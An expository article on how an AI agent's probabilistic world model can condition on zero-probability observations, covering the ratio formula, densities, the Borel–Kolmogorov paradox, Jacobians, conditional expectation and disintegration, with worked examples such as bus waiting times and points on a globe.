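# How AI world models should update on observations they assigned zero probability

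## When does an agent observe something it gave probability zero?

Conditional probability is the probability of one event supposing that another has happened. In the standard account of learning from evidence, an agent that observes something replaces each of its old probabilities with that probability conditional on the observation. The usual formula for the new probability divides by the probability the agent gave the observation beforehand. If that was zero, the result is undefined, and mathematicians and philosophers have looked for an alternative since at least 1933.

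Every time an agent takes an exact reading of a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, a distance or a waiting time, it observes something it gave probability zero.

### World models, events and the ratio formula

In AI research, the agent's probabilities form part of its "world model". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, says the field has no consensus on what a world model is. It describes the agent's situation with a hidden state of the environment, an observation model that gives the probability of each observation in each state, and a belief about the state that the agent updates as observations arrive. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) lists similar components and adds a model of rewards. Only the probabilistic part is needed for the question of updating, so here a world model means an agent's joint probability distribution over hidden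 states of the world and its own observations.

Suppose a robot in front of a door gives probability 0.6 to the door being open. Its sensor reads "clear" with probability 0.9 when the door is open and 0.2 when it is shut. The joint distribution has four entries: open and clear 0.54, open and blocked 0.06, shut and clear 0.08, shut and blocked 0.32. If the sensor reads "clear", the two entries with that reading total 0.62, so the robot's new probability for an open door is 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87.

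"The sensor reads clear" is an event, which in probability theory means a set of outcomes. Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English edition of the 1933 monograph that gave the subject its usual axioms, takes two tosses of a coin as an example. There are four outcomes, and the event "the same face twice" is the set containing heads-heads and tails-tails. Each event gets a number that is zero or more, the set of all outcomes gets 1, and the probabilities of events with no outcome in common add up. Kolmogorov then defines conditional probability by the ratio formula that the robot has just used:

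P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is greater than 0.

So the probability that a fair die landed on 1, given that it landed odd, is 1/6 divided by 3/6, which is 1/3.

The formula P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B) is undefined when P(B) is 0. "A and B" cannot be more probable than B, so the numerator is also 0 and the quotient is 0/0. In *Conditional Probabilities*, a survey of the competing theories, Easwaran notes that they all keep the product form, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(A and B), as an axiom. But when P(B) is 0, any value of P(A given B), such as 0.3 or 0.9, satisfies this equation.

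In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) calls this the zero denominator problem and uses it to argue that the ratio formula is not an adequate definition of conditional probability. The formula leaves some conditional probabilities undefined even though their values look obvious. For example, given that a continuous quantity X takes exactly the value x, the probability that X equals x should be 1, and the probability that an unrelated fair coin lands heads should still be 1/2.

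### Why some readings must get probability zero

Perhaps the agent should never assign zero probability to an observation. This is easy when the list of possible observations is finite. In the observation model of *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026), every pairing of a state with an observation starts with a positive "pseudo-count", as if the agent had already seen it some small number of times, so every observation on the list has a positive probability.

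Nobody can follow the advice for a continuous quantity. Consider an infinitely fine dart that lands somewhere between 0 and 1. The dart can land on only one point, so the probabilities of any finite collection of points add up to at most 1. This means that at most ten points can have probability 1/10 or more, and in general at most n points can have probability 1/n or more. Every positive number is at least 1/n for some whole number n, so every point with positive probability belongs to one of these finite batches. Joining the batches end to end gives a single list of all such points. But the points between 0 and 1 are uncountable, which means that no list contains them all, even an infinite one. Uncountably many points are therefore missing from the list, and each of them has probability zero.

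Hájek gives the proof in full, along with a second example, a radium atom that may decay at any exact moment. The argument holds even if the dart is more likely to land in some regions than in others. A model may assign positive probability to particular readings, such as the top mark of a gauge that tends to stick there, but only to countably many of them.

There are two ways to avoid giving some possibilities in an uncountable space probability zero. One is to enlarge the number system with infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that anyone who wants every possibility in such a space to have positive probability must do this, and so must abandon Kolmogorov's theory. The other is to deny that an agent ever faces uncountably many possibilities, on the ground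 that minds are finite or that physics makes space and time grainy. Easwaran answers both arguments. Quantum mechanics ties precision in one quantity to spread in another, but it doesn't limit how precise either can be. And a finite mind can still take seriously each hypothesis of the form "this quantity exceeds p/q", for whole numbers p and q. There are only countably many of these hypotheses, but together they determine an exact real value. This reply concerns what an agent can consider, and leaves open whether a digital sensor, which returns finitely many digits, ever gives the agent an observation it assigned probability zero.

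Kolmogorov stated explicitly that an impossible event has probability zero under his axioms, but an event with probability zero need not be impossible. A zero supports only the practical expectation that the event will not occur in a single trial, and even that expectation makes sense only for an outcome named in advance. A dart thrown at a board will land somewhere, and wherever it lands, that point had probability zero. Hájek makes a similar observation about a fair coin tossed forever. An endless run of heads has probability zero, but so does every other sequence, and one of them has to occur.

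### Density and support

Since single points get probability zero, a continuous model uses density to separate likely readings from unlikely ones. Density is probability per unit of length (or of area or volume, in more dimensions). If the dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a strip half a metre long, its density is 2 per metre, and the probability that it lands within a particular centimetre is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. The density is not itself a probability, and its value depends on the units, since 2 per metre is the same density as 0.02 per centimetre. Multiplying the density by a width, or adding it up over a region, gives a probability.

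The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set of values that contains all its probability. On a line, a point belongs to the support when every interval around it, however narrow, has positive probability. Because the support is closed, the dart's support includes both ends of the strip as well as everything between them, but not a point ten centimetres past the end. Every individual point on the wall has probability zero, but only the points on the strip are in the support.

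### Exact readings, exact relations and ruled-out readings

An agent can meet a zero-probability event in three quite different situations, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

An agent most often observes something it gave probability zero when it receives an exact reading from a continuous sensor. For example, a thermometer might show exactly 21.3 degrees. The agent's model gave that value probability zero, but the value lies in the model's support, meaning that every interval around it had positive probability. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, remark that this case is common enough for textbooks to provide a separate update formula for it.

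Sometimes an agent instead learns an exact relation, such as that two continuous quantities X and Y are equal, without learning the value of either. Trésor and Lukashchuk mention physical laws that hold a system to an equilibrium, and parameters such as a direction in space, whose three squared coordinates must sum to 1. The model allowed for these events too, but they don't come with a measured variable. "X equals Y" can mean that the difference of the two is 0 or that their ratio is 1, and the textbook formula can give different answers for the difference and the ratio. This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, best known from the example of a random point on a sphere.

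The remaining case is a reading outside the support of the agent's distribution. For example, a clock reports a waiting time of −3 minutes to an agent whose model allows only positive waits. The model gave probability zero to the whole range from −3.5 to −2.5, not only to the exact value −3. The distribution has no information about what to believe after such a reading, so the agent must use information from elsewhere. This can also happen in a model with finitely many outcomes. Hájek describes an agent who learns that a die landed odd, updates on it, and then gives probability zero to its having landed even. If the agent later clearly sees that the die shows a four, the ratio formula gives 0/0.

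Hájek and Easwaran disagree about this last case. Hájek holds that the probability of "even" given "even" is 1 whatever the agent has already learned, and he counts the die among his examples against the ratio formula. Easwaran sets such examples aside because, he argues, no one updates on a condition already eliminated; a person who takes back a belief first returns to a less committed state and then conditions on the new evidence. He sees the serious problem as events that have probability zero but have not been ruled out. He seems right that these events and eliminated ones call for different remedies. But an agent can be wrong in what it eliminated and may later observe it, as when the clock shows −3. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that the most important events for a physical system, such as safety-critical failures, may never appear in a static training corpus. An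 agent that treats "never seen" as "probability zero" will have no probabilities conditional on those events.

### A wait of exactly two minutes

The routine case can be worked from start to finish. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, use a model of waiting times, which might be waits for a bus. Let θ be the rate at which buses come, in buses per minute. The agent does not know θ, and its distribution for θ before any observation (its prior) is the one that statisticians write as Gamma(2,2), with density 4θe^(−2θ). A Gamma(a,b) distribution has mean a/b, so the agent's mean rate is 2/2 = 1. Given θ, the waiting time Y follows an exponential distribution, with density θe^(−θy) at each positive y. The product of the two is the agent's whole world model, a joint density over the hidden rate and the observed wait:

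4θ²e^(−(2+y)θ).

The bus comes after exactly 2 minutes. Putting y = 2 into the joint density leaves 4θ²e^(−4θ), a curve over the possible rates. The area under it is 8/4³ = 0.125, which is the density of the reading itself, per minute, at 2 minutes. Dividing the curve by its area gives

32θ²e^(−4θ),

and this is the density of Gamma(3,4). The mean rate has fallen from 1 to 3/4. The direction makes sense, since under this model only a quarter of all waits run past 2 minutes, and a longish wait is evidence that buses are infrequent. The probability that the rate exceeds 1 drops from about 0.41 to about 0.24.

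The 0.24 is a valid conditional probability, even though the agent conditioned on an event of probability zero. The agent divided by a density, 0.125, where the ratio formula would have divided by 0. To see why this is justified, suppose the agent learns only that the wait was within some margin of 2 minutes. That event has positive probability, so the ratio formula applies.

| Margin either side of 2 minutes | Probability of the observation | Mean rate after updating |
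|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.284 | 0.817 |
| 0.5 minutes | 0.129 | 0.766 |
| 0.1 minutes | 0.0250 | 0.7506 |
| 0.01 minutes | 0.0025 | 0.75001 |

As the margin shrinks, the probability of the observation goes to zero, but the updated mean approaches 0.75, the value that the densities gave directly. This happens because the width of the interval cancels. For a narrow interval of width w, the probability that the wait falls inside it is about 0.125w, and the probability that this happens *and* the rate exceeds 1 is about 0.030w. The updated probability that the rate exceeds 1 is the ratio of the two, about 0.24 for any small w. Dividing the densities gives the same ratio because it cancels w before taking the limit. Changing units doesn't affect the ratio either. In hours, the density of the reading is 7.5 instead of 0.125, and the joint density in the numerator grows by the same factor of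 60.

Yan and colleagues give this shrinking-interval argument in general form. It requires the density of the reading to be positive at the observed value and the densities involved to be continuous there. The interval need not be symmetrical, so one that extends twice as far above 2 minutes as below gives the same limit.

They were answering Mosegaard and Curtis, who argued in a 2024 preprint that conditional densities are ill-defined and that Bayes' theorem therefore fails for continuous quantities. They reply that the agent conditions on the variable Y, not on the isolated event "Y = 2". This gives an updated distribution for every possible wait, here Gamma(3, 2+y), and the agent uses the one for the wait it observed. These distributions also have to fit together. The updated mean is 3/(2+y), which is higher than 1 after a short wait and lower after a long one, and its average over all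 possible waits, weighted by their density, is exactly 1, the mean the agent started with. There is no such check on an answer for a single isolated event. A measure-theoretic account of conditioning on a variable makes all this rigorous.

Dividing densities works only for observations within the support. At y = −3, the joint density is zero for every rate, so the area under the curve is also zero and the division gives 0/0, as the ratio formula did.

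## Why can one zero-probability event have several conditional probabilities?

For a waiting time of exactly 2 minutes, every way of shrinking an interval around the reading led to the same update. The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox arises with other zero-probability events, such as a circle on a sphere or the relation X = Y. Sets with very different shapes can shrink to the same event, and the conditional probabilities inside those sets can approach different numbers.

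### A random point on a great circle

Suppose a point lands at random on the surface of a globe, so that equal areas have equal probability. A great circle, such as the equator or any full circle through both poles, cuts the globe into two equal halves. The agent learns that the point lies on the great circle through the poles and Greenwich. What is the probability that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator?

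One answer comes from symmetry. The globe is the same in every direction, so arcs of equal length on the circle seem equally probable. The circle crosses the equator twice, and 60 degrees of arc around each crossing lie within 30 degrees of the equator. That makes 120 degrees out of 360, so the probability is 1/3.

The other answer comes from latitude, longitude and the usual division of densities. Let the globe have radius 1, and measure angles in radians. The points at latitude φ form a circle of radius cos φ, so a small patch that spans dφ of latitude and dλ of longitude has area cos φ dφ dλ. The whole surface has area 4π, which makes the joint density of latitude and longitude cos φ/(4π). Longitude alone has the constant density 1/(2π). Dividing one by the other gives the density of latitude at a known longitude:

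cos φ / 2.

This holds at every longitude, so it holds on both halves of the great circle, the one through Greenwich and the one on the far side of the globe. The probability that the latitude is between −30 and 30 degrees is (sin 30° + sin 30°)/2 = 1/2.

Both calculations are correct, but they use different sets that shrink to the circle. An agent that knows the longitude to within half a degree has narrowed the point down to a wedge, like a slice of an orange. On the Earth, this wedge is about 111 kilometres wide at the equator, 56 at latitude 60 and only 2 at latitude 89. Half of its area lies within 30 degrees of the equator, however thin the wedge is. The symmetry argument applies instead to a band containing every point within, say, 55 kilometres of the great circle. This band is equally wide all the way round, and as it narrows, the share of its area within 30 degrees of the equator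 approaches 1/3.

Wedges could also taper towards the two points where the great circle crosses the equator, rather than towards the geographical poles. Most of their area would then lie near the poles, and the probability of being within 30 degrees of the equator would be 1 − sin 60°, or about 0.13.

Which answer is right depends on how the agent learns that the point is on the circle. *Radon-Nikodym theorem and conditioning* (2015), a set of lecture notes from Tel Aviv University, gives two examples. In the first, somebody fixes a north pole in advance and reports the great circle that passes through the pole and the random point. Given that report, the point has the wedge distribution. In the second, somebody looks at the random point, picks a great circle at random from all those that pass through it, and reports that one. Given that report, the point is uniformly distributed on the circle.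 The agent could hear the same circle reported in both cases. The notes also quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who thought that people arguing from symmetry assume the band, while a person eating slices of an orange might assume the wedge.

### The line X = Y

The paradox does not depend on the sphere's curvature, so Bungert and Wacker (2022), in *The lion in the attic*, prefer to set it in a flat plane, where the mathematics is easier to follow.

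Let X and Y be independent, each uniform between 0 and 1. The pair (X, Y) is then a random point in the unit square, and the probability of any region is its area. The agent learns that X = Y, so the point lies on the diagonal. What is the probability that X is above 1/2?

If the agent reads X = Y as "the difference Y − X is 0", it can first condition on the difference being less than some small ε in either direction. The points that meet this condition form a strip along the diagonal. The strip is 2ε tall at each value of X, except near the two corners, where the edge of the square cuts it off. All values of X away from the corners are therefore equally likely. Rotating the square by 180 degrees swaps the two halves of the strip, so the probability that X is above 1/2 is exactly 1/2 for every ε.

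If the agent reads X = Y as "the ratio Y/X is 1", it first conditions on the ratio being between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so Y differs from X by less than εX. The points that qualify form a wedge with its tip at the corner where both quantities are 0. The wedge is 2εx tall at each value x of X, which makes large values of X more likely relative to small ones. The probability that X is above 1/2 is 0.738 when ε = 0.1 and 0.749 when ε = 0.01, and it approaches 3/4 as ε shrinks to 0.

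Dividing densities gives the same two numbers. The joint density of X and the difference is 1 along the diagonal, so X stays uniform and has probability 1/2 of exceeding 1/2. Let r be the ratio, so y = rx. When r changes by a small amount dr, y changes by x dr, so the joint density of X and the ratio is x. At r = 1, the area under this density from x = 0 to x = 1 is 1/2. Dividing by that area gives the conditional density 2x, which puts 3/4 of the probability above 1/2.

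The disagreement can be more striking with normal distributions. Bungert and Wacker take two independent standard normal variables, X and Y, and the line X + Y = 0, which is also the line Y/X = −1. Conditioning on the sum gives X the density exp(−x²)/√π, which is highest at x = 0. Conditioning on the ratio gives X the density |x| exp(−x²), which is zero at x = 0. The probability that X lies between −1/2 and 1/2 is 0.52 when conditioning on the sum and 0.22 when conditioning on the ratio.

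The study notes *Borel Paradox* retell a story that Proschan and Presnell published in 1998, about a statistics exam that asked for the distribution of Y given Y = X, where X and Y are independent standard normals. Some students conditioned on Y − X being 0 and others on Y/X being 1. A third reading conditions on an indicator, a variable that equals 1 when Y = X and 0 otherwise. All three are correct translations of the question. The indicator is the least helpful because it equals 1 with probability zero and has no other values near 1 from which to take a limit.

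### How to get almost any answer

The difference and the ratio are two members of a large family. Choose any positive function w, and let the agent condition on

V = (Y − X)/w(X) = 0.

Because V is the difference between X and Y divided by a positive number, w(X), V = 0 is the same event as X = Y. But V is within ε of 0 when Y is within εw(X) of X. The region around the diagonal is therefore 2εw(x) tall at each x, and as ε shrinks to 0, the density of X approaches w(x) divided by the integral of w from 0 to 1. The only other requirement is that this integral be finite.

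The ratio Y/X corresponds to w(x) = x, since (Y − X)/X = Y/X − 1. (At x = 0 this w is zero and the ratio is undefined, but a single point makes no difference.) Suppose X and Y are the completed fractions of two jobs. An agent might equally well compare the fractions still to be done and condition on (1 − Y)/(1 − X) being 1. That corresponds to w(x) = 1 − x and reverses the answer given by Y/X.

| Variable and its value | w(x) | Density of X given X = Y | Probability that X is above 1/2 |
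|---|---|---|---|
| Y − X = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y/X = 1 | x | 2x | 0.75 |
| (1 − Y)/(1 − X) = 1 | 1 − x | 2(1 − x) | 0.25 |
| (Y − X)/X⁹ = 0 | x⁹ | 10x⁹ | 0.999 |

To get any chosen probability p strictly between 0 and 1, let w(x) be p when x is above 1/2 and 1 − p otherwise. Bungert and Wacker cite a paper by Arnold and Robertson whose title states the conclusion: "The Conditional Distribution of X given X = Y Can Be Almost Anything!"

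Bungert and Wacker also give a general formula that explains where w comes from. They weight each point of the event by 1 divided by the rate at which the conditioning variable changes there as one coordinate moves and the others stay fixed. Where the variable changes slowly, points farther from the line still fall within the margin, so that part of the line gets more probability. The variable (Y − X)/w(X) changes at the rate 1/w(x) as Y moves, so the weight is w(x). For the two normal quantities, they suggest conditioning on (X + Y) exp((X − Y)²) = 0, which is again the line X + Y = 0. On that line the variable changes at the rate exp(4x²), so the density of X becomes proportional to exp(−5x²), and the probability that X lies between −1/2 and 1/2 rises to 0.89.

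The function w may depend on something unrelated to X or Y. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and the agent's margin for the difference Y − X is three times as wide after heads as after tails. In the limit the agent still learns exactly that X = Y, but heads has probability 3/4. Heads keeps probability 1/2 when the margin does not depend on the coin. The event X = Y alone does not guarantee this probability, though Hájek took it as obvious that a zero-probability observation should leave an unrelated coin at 1/2.

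The difficulty in the (1 − Y)/(1 − X) row also arose in engineering. Engineers studying random signals, such as the height of the sea at a buoy, wanted to know how long a signal stays above its average level after rising through it. This requires conditioning on a rise through the average at exactly time 0, which has probability zero. The statistician Georg Lindgren, in a paper for a 2019 congress, credits Kac and Slepian with giving the condition a precise meaning in 1959. They supposed that the crossing happens within a short window of time, then shrank the window. One could instead suppose that at time 0 the signal is rising and its height is within a small margin of the average, then shrink the margin.

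These two procedures give different probabilities for how steep the crossing is. A signal that rises with slope s will cross within the next h seconds if it starts no more than about sh below the average. This starting range is proportional to s, so the time window gives more weight to steep crossings, just as the ratio gave more weight to large values of X. The height margin adds no such weight. For a Gaussian signal whose statistics do not change over time, the probability that the slope exceeds one standard deviation is 0.61 under the time window and 0.32 under the height margin. Kac and Slepian justified their choice by showing that the time window reproduces the frequencies an observer would find by recording every upward crossing over a very long period.

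### Why relabelling a measured variable is harmless

Changing from the difference to the ratio can move a probability from 1/2 to 3/4, but changing how an ordinary reading is recorded doesn't affect the update. For example, an agent makes the same update whether a wait is recorded in minutes, as its logarithm, or as its square.

Let θ be the hidden state and Y the reading, with joint density f(θ, y), and let f(y) be the density of the reading alone. Let Z = g(Y) be a new label for the reading, where g is smooth, its slope g′(y) is never zero, and different values of Y always get different labels. A narrow interval of width dy around y becomes an interval of width |g′(y)| dy around g(y). It holds the same probability as before, so every density at that reading is divided by |g′(y)|, a factor known as the Jacobian. The new joint density is f(θ, y)/|g′(y)|, and the new density of the reading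 is f(y)/|g′(y)|. The agent divides one by the other:

[f(θ, y)/|g′(y)|] / [f(y)/|g′(y)|] = f(θ, y)/f(y).

The Jacobian cancels because it depends on the reading and not on θ, so the updated distribution is the same as before.

We can check this with the bus that came after exactly 2 minutes. If the agent records the square of the wait, the reading is 4. The slope of y² at y = 2 is also 4, so both densities are divided by 4. The joint density falls from 4θ²e^(−4θ) to θ²e^(−4θ), and the density of the reading falls from 0.125 to 0.03125. Their quotient is still 32θ²e^(−4θ).

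The result can also be stated without densities. A level set of a variable is the set of all outcomes at which the variable takes one particular value. A variable's level sets form a partition, meaning that they cover all the outcomes without overlapping. Relabelling the values renames the level sets but doesn't change the partition. Kolmogorov states that two variables produce the same partition exactly when their values correspond one to one, and that the conditional probabilities are then the same. This version doesn't require g to be smooth.

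The ratio Y/X and the difference Y − X carry different information, since an agent told that the difference is 0.1 cannot work out the ratio. The level sets of the difference are parallel lines, while those of the ratio are rays from a corner of the square. The only line they share is the diagonal. Changing the variable from Y − X to (Y − X)/w(X) multiplies the joint density on the diagonal by w(x). This factor varies along the diagonal, so it does not cancel when the density is normalized. The conditional distribution therefore depends on which family of level sets the agent places the event in.

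This reassurance applies when the agent learns a single value of the variable, but can fail when it learns only that the variable has one of two values. The philosopher Alexander Pruss imagines a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a round target of radius 1. Let R be its distance from the centre, and suppose the agent learns that R is either 1/3 or 2/3. The density of R is 2r, which is twice as high at 2/3 as at 1/3, so R = 1/3 seems to have probability 1/3. But the agent has also learned that R² is either 1/9 or 4/9, and R² is uniform between 0 and 1, so the two distances seem equally probable. The answers differ because the Jacobian of the change from R to R² is 2r, which has a different value at each distance and so no longer cancels. Suppose somebody paints two thin rings on the target, one at each distance, and reports only that the dart hit paint. The inner ring has probability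 1/3 if the rings are equally wide, and 1/2 if they have equal areas.

The other restriction is that the reading's margin of error must not vary with the hidden quantity. Tel Aviv University's *Probability for mathematicians* (2013) compares two ways of approaching Y = 0, through −ε < Y < ε and through −ε|X| < Y < ε|X|. If X and Y are independent standard normals, the probability that X is at most 1 approaches 0.84 with the fixed margin and 0.70 with the varying one as ε shrinks to 0. So "Y equals 0" determines a single conditional probability only if we assume that the agent could not have distinguished 0 from nearby values of Y, rather than of some mixture of Y and X.

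### Bertrand, Borel and Kolmogorov

The paradox began with a question in an 1889 textbook by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. As *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) recounts, Bertrand asked for the probability that two random points on a sphere lie within 10 minutes of arc (a sixth of a degree) of each other. One can fix the first point and calculate the share of the sphere's surface that lies within 10 minutes of it, which is about 2.1 in a million. One can also fix the great circle through both points. That circle contains 2160 arcs of 10 minutes, and two of them touch the first point, so the probability is 2/2160, or about 930 in a million. Bertrand thought both answers were equally good and blamed the question, because "at random" was not precise enough.

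Émile Borel disagreed in his own 1909 textbook. He argued that the answer from areas was correct and that the other answer was based on the mistaken assumption that arcs of equal length on the great circle have equal probability. A circle with no width has probability zero, so Borel replaced it with a thin bundle of great circles through the first point. The bundle has no width at that point and is widest 90 degrees away, so the second point is much more likely to be in the wide part.

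The wedge density supports Borel's answer. With the first point as a pole, the probability that the second lies within 10 minutes of it is (1 − cos 10′)/2 on every great circle through it, again about 2.1 in a million. A probability that is the same on every circle must also be the overall probability. Bertrand's uniform arcs fail this test because they give a probability more than 400 times too large.

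Borel then asked how anyone would measure a longitude. An astronomer measures an angle, and the same error in the angle covers more ground at the equator than near the poles. A surveyor might instead lay a line of markers along each of many meridians, but would have to make the markers thinner towards the poles to keep them from overlapping. Both methods produce wedges. Shafer and Vovk draw a general rule from Borel's treatment: when a zero-probability event stands in for a real observation of positive probability, one should update on the real observation first and take the limit afterwards.

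In 1933 Kolmogorov analysed the paradox using complete circles through two fixed poles, with latitude running from −180 to 180 degrees around each circle. He found the density |cos φ|/4, which is the wedge answer spread over the whole circle instead of half of it. This contradicts the claim that the distribution on the circle must be uniform. Kolmogorov concluded that one may not condition on a zero-probability hypothesis in isolation. The circle has a distribution of latitude only as a member of a partition of the sphere, here the partition into circles through the two poles. If the same circle is instead the equator among the parallels of a tilted globe, its neighbours no longer meet it, and the distribution along it is uniform.

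## What is settled by conditioning on a measured variable?

Kolmogorov's theory allows an agent to learn from an exact reading by the method already used for the bus. The agent works out a posterior distribution for every value of the measured variable, checks that these posteriors average to its prior, and uses the one for the value it observes.

The averaging requirement can determine an answer that the event alone leaves open. Suppose a tank fills steadily for one hour, drains steadily for two, and repeats. An agent looks at the gauge at a random moment in the cycle and finds the tank exactly half full. The probability that the tank is draining is 2/3. The tank drains two thirds of the time, so answering 2/3 at every level makes the posteriors average to the right number. This answer also agrees with a less exact reading, since the level spends 1.2 minutes between 49% and 51% while filling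 and 2.4 minutes while draining. Only two moments fit the exact reading, 30 minutes and 2 hours into the cycle, and every moment has the same density, which might suggest 1/2. But the same reasoning would give 1/2 at every other level too, and the posteriors would then average to 1/2 instead of 2/3.

### Sigma-algebras and conditional expectation

Kolmogorov's definition requires the posteriors to average correctly both overall and within every event that depends only on the measured variable, such as "the tank is more than half full". All such events together form a sigma-algebra.

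A sigma-algebra is a collection of events that includes the set of all outcomes. If it includes an event A, it also includes "not A", and if it includes events A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, it also includes "at least one of them happens". The sigma-algebra generated by a variable Y, written σ(Y), contains every event of the form "Y lies in B", where B is an interval or a set built from intervals by these operations. If Y is the wait for a bus, σ(Y) contains "the wait exceeds 2 minutes" but not "buses come at a rate above 1 per minute", because the wait doesn't determine the rate. A wait and its square generate the same sigma-algebra, while Y − X and Y/X generate different ones.

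The conditional expectation of a quantity X given Y is a function m(Y) of the reading that has the same total as X over every event in σ(Y). The total over an event is the expected value when outcomes outside the event count as 0. In the bus model, the updated mean rate after a wait of y minutes was 3/(2+y). We can check this on the event "the wait exceeds 2 minutes" by multiplying 3/(2+y) by the density of the wait, 8/(2+y)³, and integrating from 2 upwards. This gives 1/8, which is also the total of the rate itself over that event. Dividing by the event's probability, 1/4, gives a mean rate of 1/2 for waits of more than 2 minutes by either calculation.

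The Radon–Nikodym theorem guarantees that such a function exists whenever X has a finite mean. Any two such functions can differ only on a set of readings with total probability zero. If one were larger than the other on a set of readings with positive probability, that set would be an event in σ(Y), and the two functions would have different totals over it, but the definition requires their totals to be equal.

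The conditional probability of an event A is the conditional expectation of the variable that equals 1 when A happens and 0 otherwise. If Y has density f(y), the requirement becomes

P(A and Y in B) = ∫ P(A given Y = y) f(y) dy, with the integral taken over B,

for every set of readings B.

### From single probabilities to whole distributions

An agent needs a whole posterior distribution, but Kolmogorov's definition gives conditional probabilities one event at a time. Chang and Pollard (1997), in *Conditioning as disintegration*, describe the resulting "accounting problem". For each event A, the values of P(A given Y = y) are arbitrary on some set of readings with probability zero. The probabilities of non-overlapping events must also add up, and for each list of such events this rule may fail on another set of probability zero. Because there are uncountably many events, these sets could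 together cover every reading. In the worst case, the conditional probabilities do not form a distribution at any reading.

A regular conditional distribution is a choice of these numbers that does form a probability distribution at each reading. A disintegration is slightly stronger. For a variable T, it is a family of distributions P_t, one for each value t, with two properties:

1. P_t gives probability 1 to the level set where T = t, except perhaps for values of t with total probability zero.
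2. For every event A, the average of P_t(A), weighted by the distribution of T, is P(A).

There is also a technical condition, that P_t(A) vary with t regularly enough to have an average.

Chang and Pollard state an existence theorem for general measures, which include length and area as well as probability. Let λ be a sigma-finite Radon measure on a metric space. Sigma-finite means that countably many sets of finite measure cover the space. Radon means that compact sets have finite measure and that the measure of any set can be approximated by the measures of compact sets inside it. Let T be a measurable map into a space whose sigma-algebra is countably generated and contains every single-point set. Let μ be a sigma-finite measure on that space that is positive on every set whose preimage under T has positive λ-measure. Then λ has a disintegration into measures λ_t, weighted by μ, and any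 two such disintegrations agree except on a set of values t with μ-measure zero.

An ordinary world model easily satisfies these assumptions. Every probability distribution over finitely many real quantities is Radon, and so is every distribution on a complete separable metric space. "Countably generated" means that all the events can be built from some countable list of them, and for a real-valued T the events "T exceeds r" for rational r are enough. The theorem doesn't require T to be smooth or the distribution to have a density. Its uniqueness is also stronger than in Kolmogorov's definition, because one exceptional set of readings covers all events at once.

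Chang and Pollard show that the λ_t are probability distributions exactly when μ is the distribution of T. They allow other choices of μ so that they can split area into lengths and then multiply by a density. This recovers the textbook formula, which divides a joint density by a marginal one.

Observing only the larger of two quantities illustrates what the theorem adds to the textbook formula. Let X and Y be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the agent observe only their maximum, m. The point (X, Y) must then lie on the top or right edge of the square [0, m] × [0, m], and its conditional distribution is uniform along those two edges. Although the maximum is not smooth where X = Y and the conditional distributions have no density over the plane, averaging them over m recovers the original distribution of (X, Y). For example, the conditional probability that X is below 1/2 is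 1 when m is below 1/2 and 1/(4m) otherwise. Weighted by 2m, the density of the maximum, these values average to 1/2, the unconditional probability that X is below 1/2.

Without a disintegration, dividing densities can give wrong answers. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) considers a standard normal X and the observation Z = X². By symmetry, the disintegration gives √z and −√z probability 1/2 each, so if Z = 4, X is equally likely to be 2 or −2. Suppose an agent instead follows the usual advice to use probabilities for discrete quantities and densities for continuous ones. Z counts as discrete given X, because X determines it, but Z on its own is continuous and has a density. Bayes' rule then gives 2 and −2 a "probability" of 2 each.

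Disintegrations also give the same result whether an agent updates in steps or all at once. If a second bus comes exactly 1 minute after the first, the agent can update Gamma(3,4) on the second wait or condition on both waits together, and either way it gets Gamma(4,5). In *Probabilistic Divide-and-Conquer*, DeSalvo (2014) uses this kind of consistency to simulate outcomes given a zero-probability observation. He draws one part of the outcome from its conditional distribution given the observation, then the rest given both the observation and the first part. Drawing whole outcomes and discarding those that don't match the observation would never finish, since a match has probability zero.

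### The density on a level set

Chang and Pollard's theorem guarantees a disintegration but doesn't give a recipe for one. Da Costa, Pförtner and Cockayne (2025), in *Constructive Disintegration and Conditional Modes*, supply a formula for smooth observations. Let the outcome x have density f(x), and let the agent observe h(x) = y. On the level set where h equals y, the conditional density is proportional to

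f(x) / J(x).

This density is per unit of length if the level set is a curve, or per unit of area if it is a surface. J(x) is a Jacobian factor, computed from the derivatives of h in the directions perpendicular to the level set. When the reading is a single number, J(x) is the length of the gradient of h, which is how fast the reading changes as the outcome moves perpendicular to the level set.

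The formula requires h to be continuously differentiable near almost every outcome, with a derivative that can produce a change in any direction in the space of readings. For a single reading, this means the gradient is not zero. If h is linear, J is the same everywhere and cancels, leaving the restricted density, which is the original density cut down to the level set and rescaled to total 1. For nonlinear h, the restricted density generally differs from the disintegration.

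The tank is a one-dimensional case. Its level changes by one tankful per hour while filling and by half a tankful per hour while draining, so J is 1 at the filling moment and 1/2 at the draining moment. Weighting each moment by 1/J gives weights of 1 and 2, or probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The restricted density, which ignores J, gives each moment a probability of 1/2.

The same factor gives the earlier answers for the diagonal and the globe. At the point (x, x), the gradient of Y/X has length √2/x, so the density is proportional to x. Longitude changes at the rate 1/cos φ per unit of distance east, which gives the wedge density.

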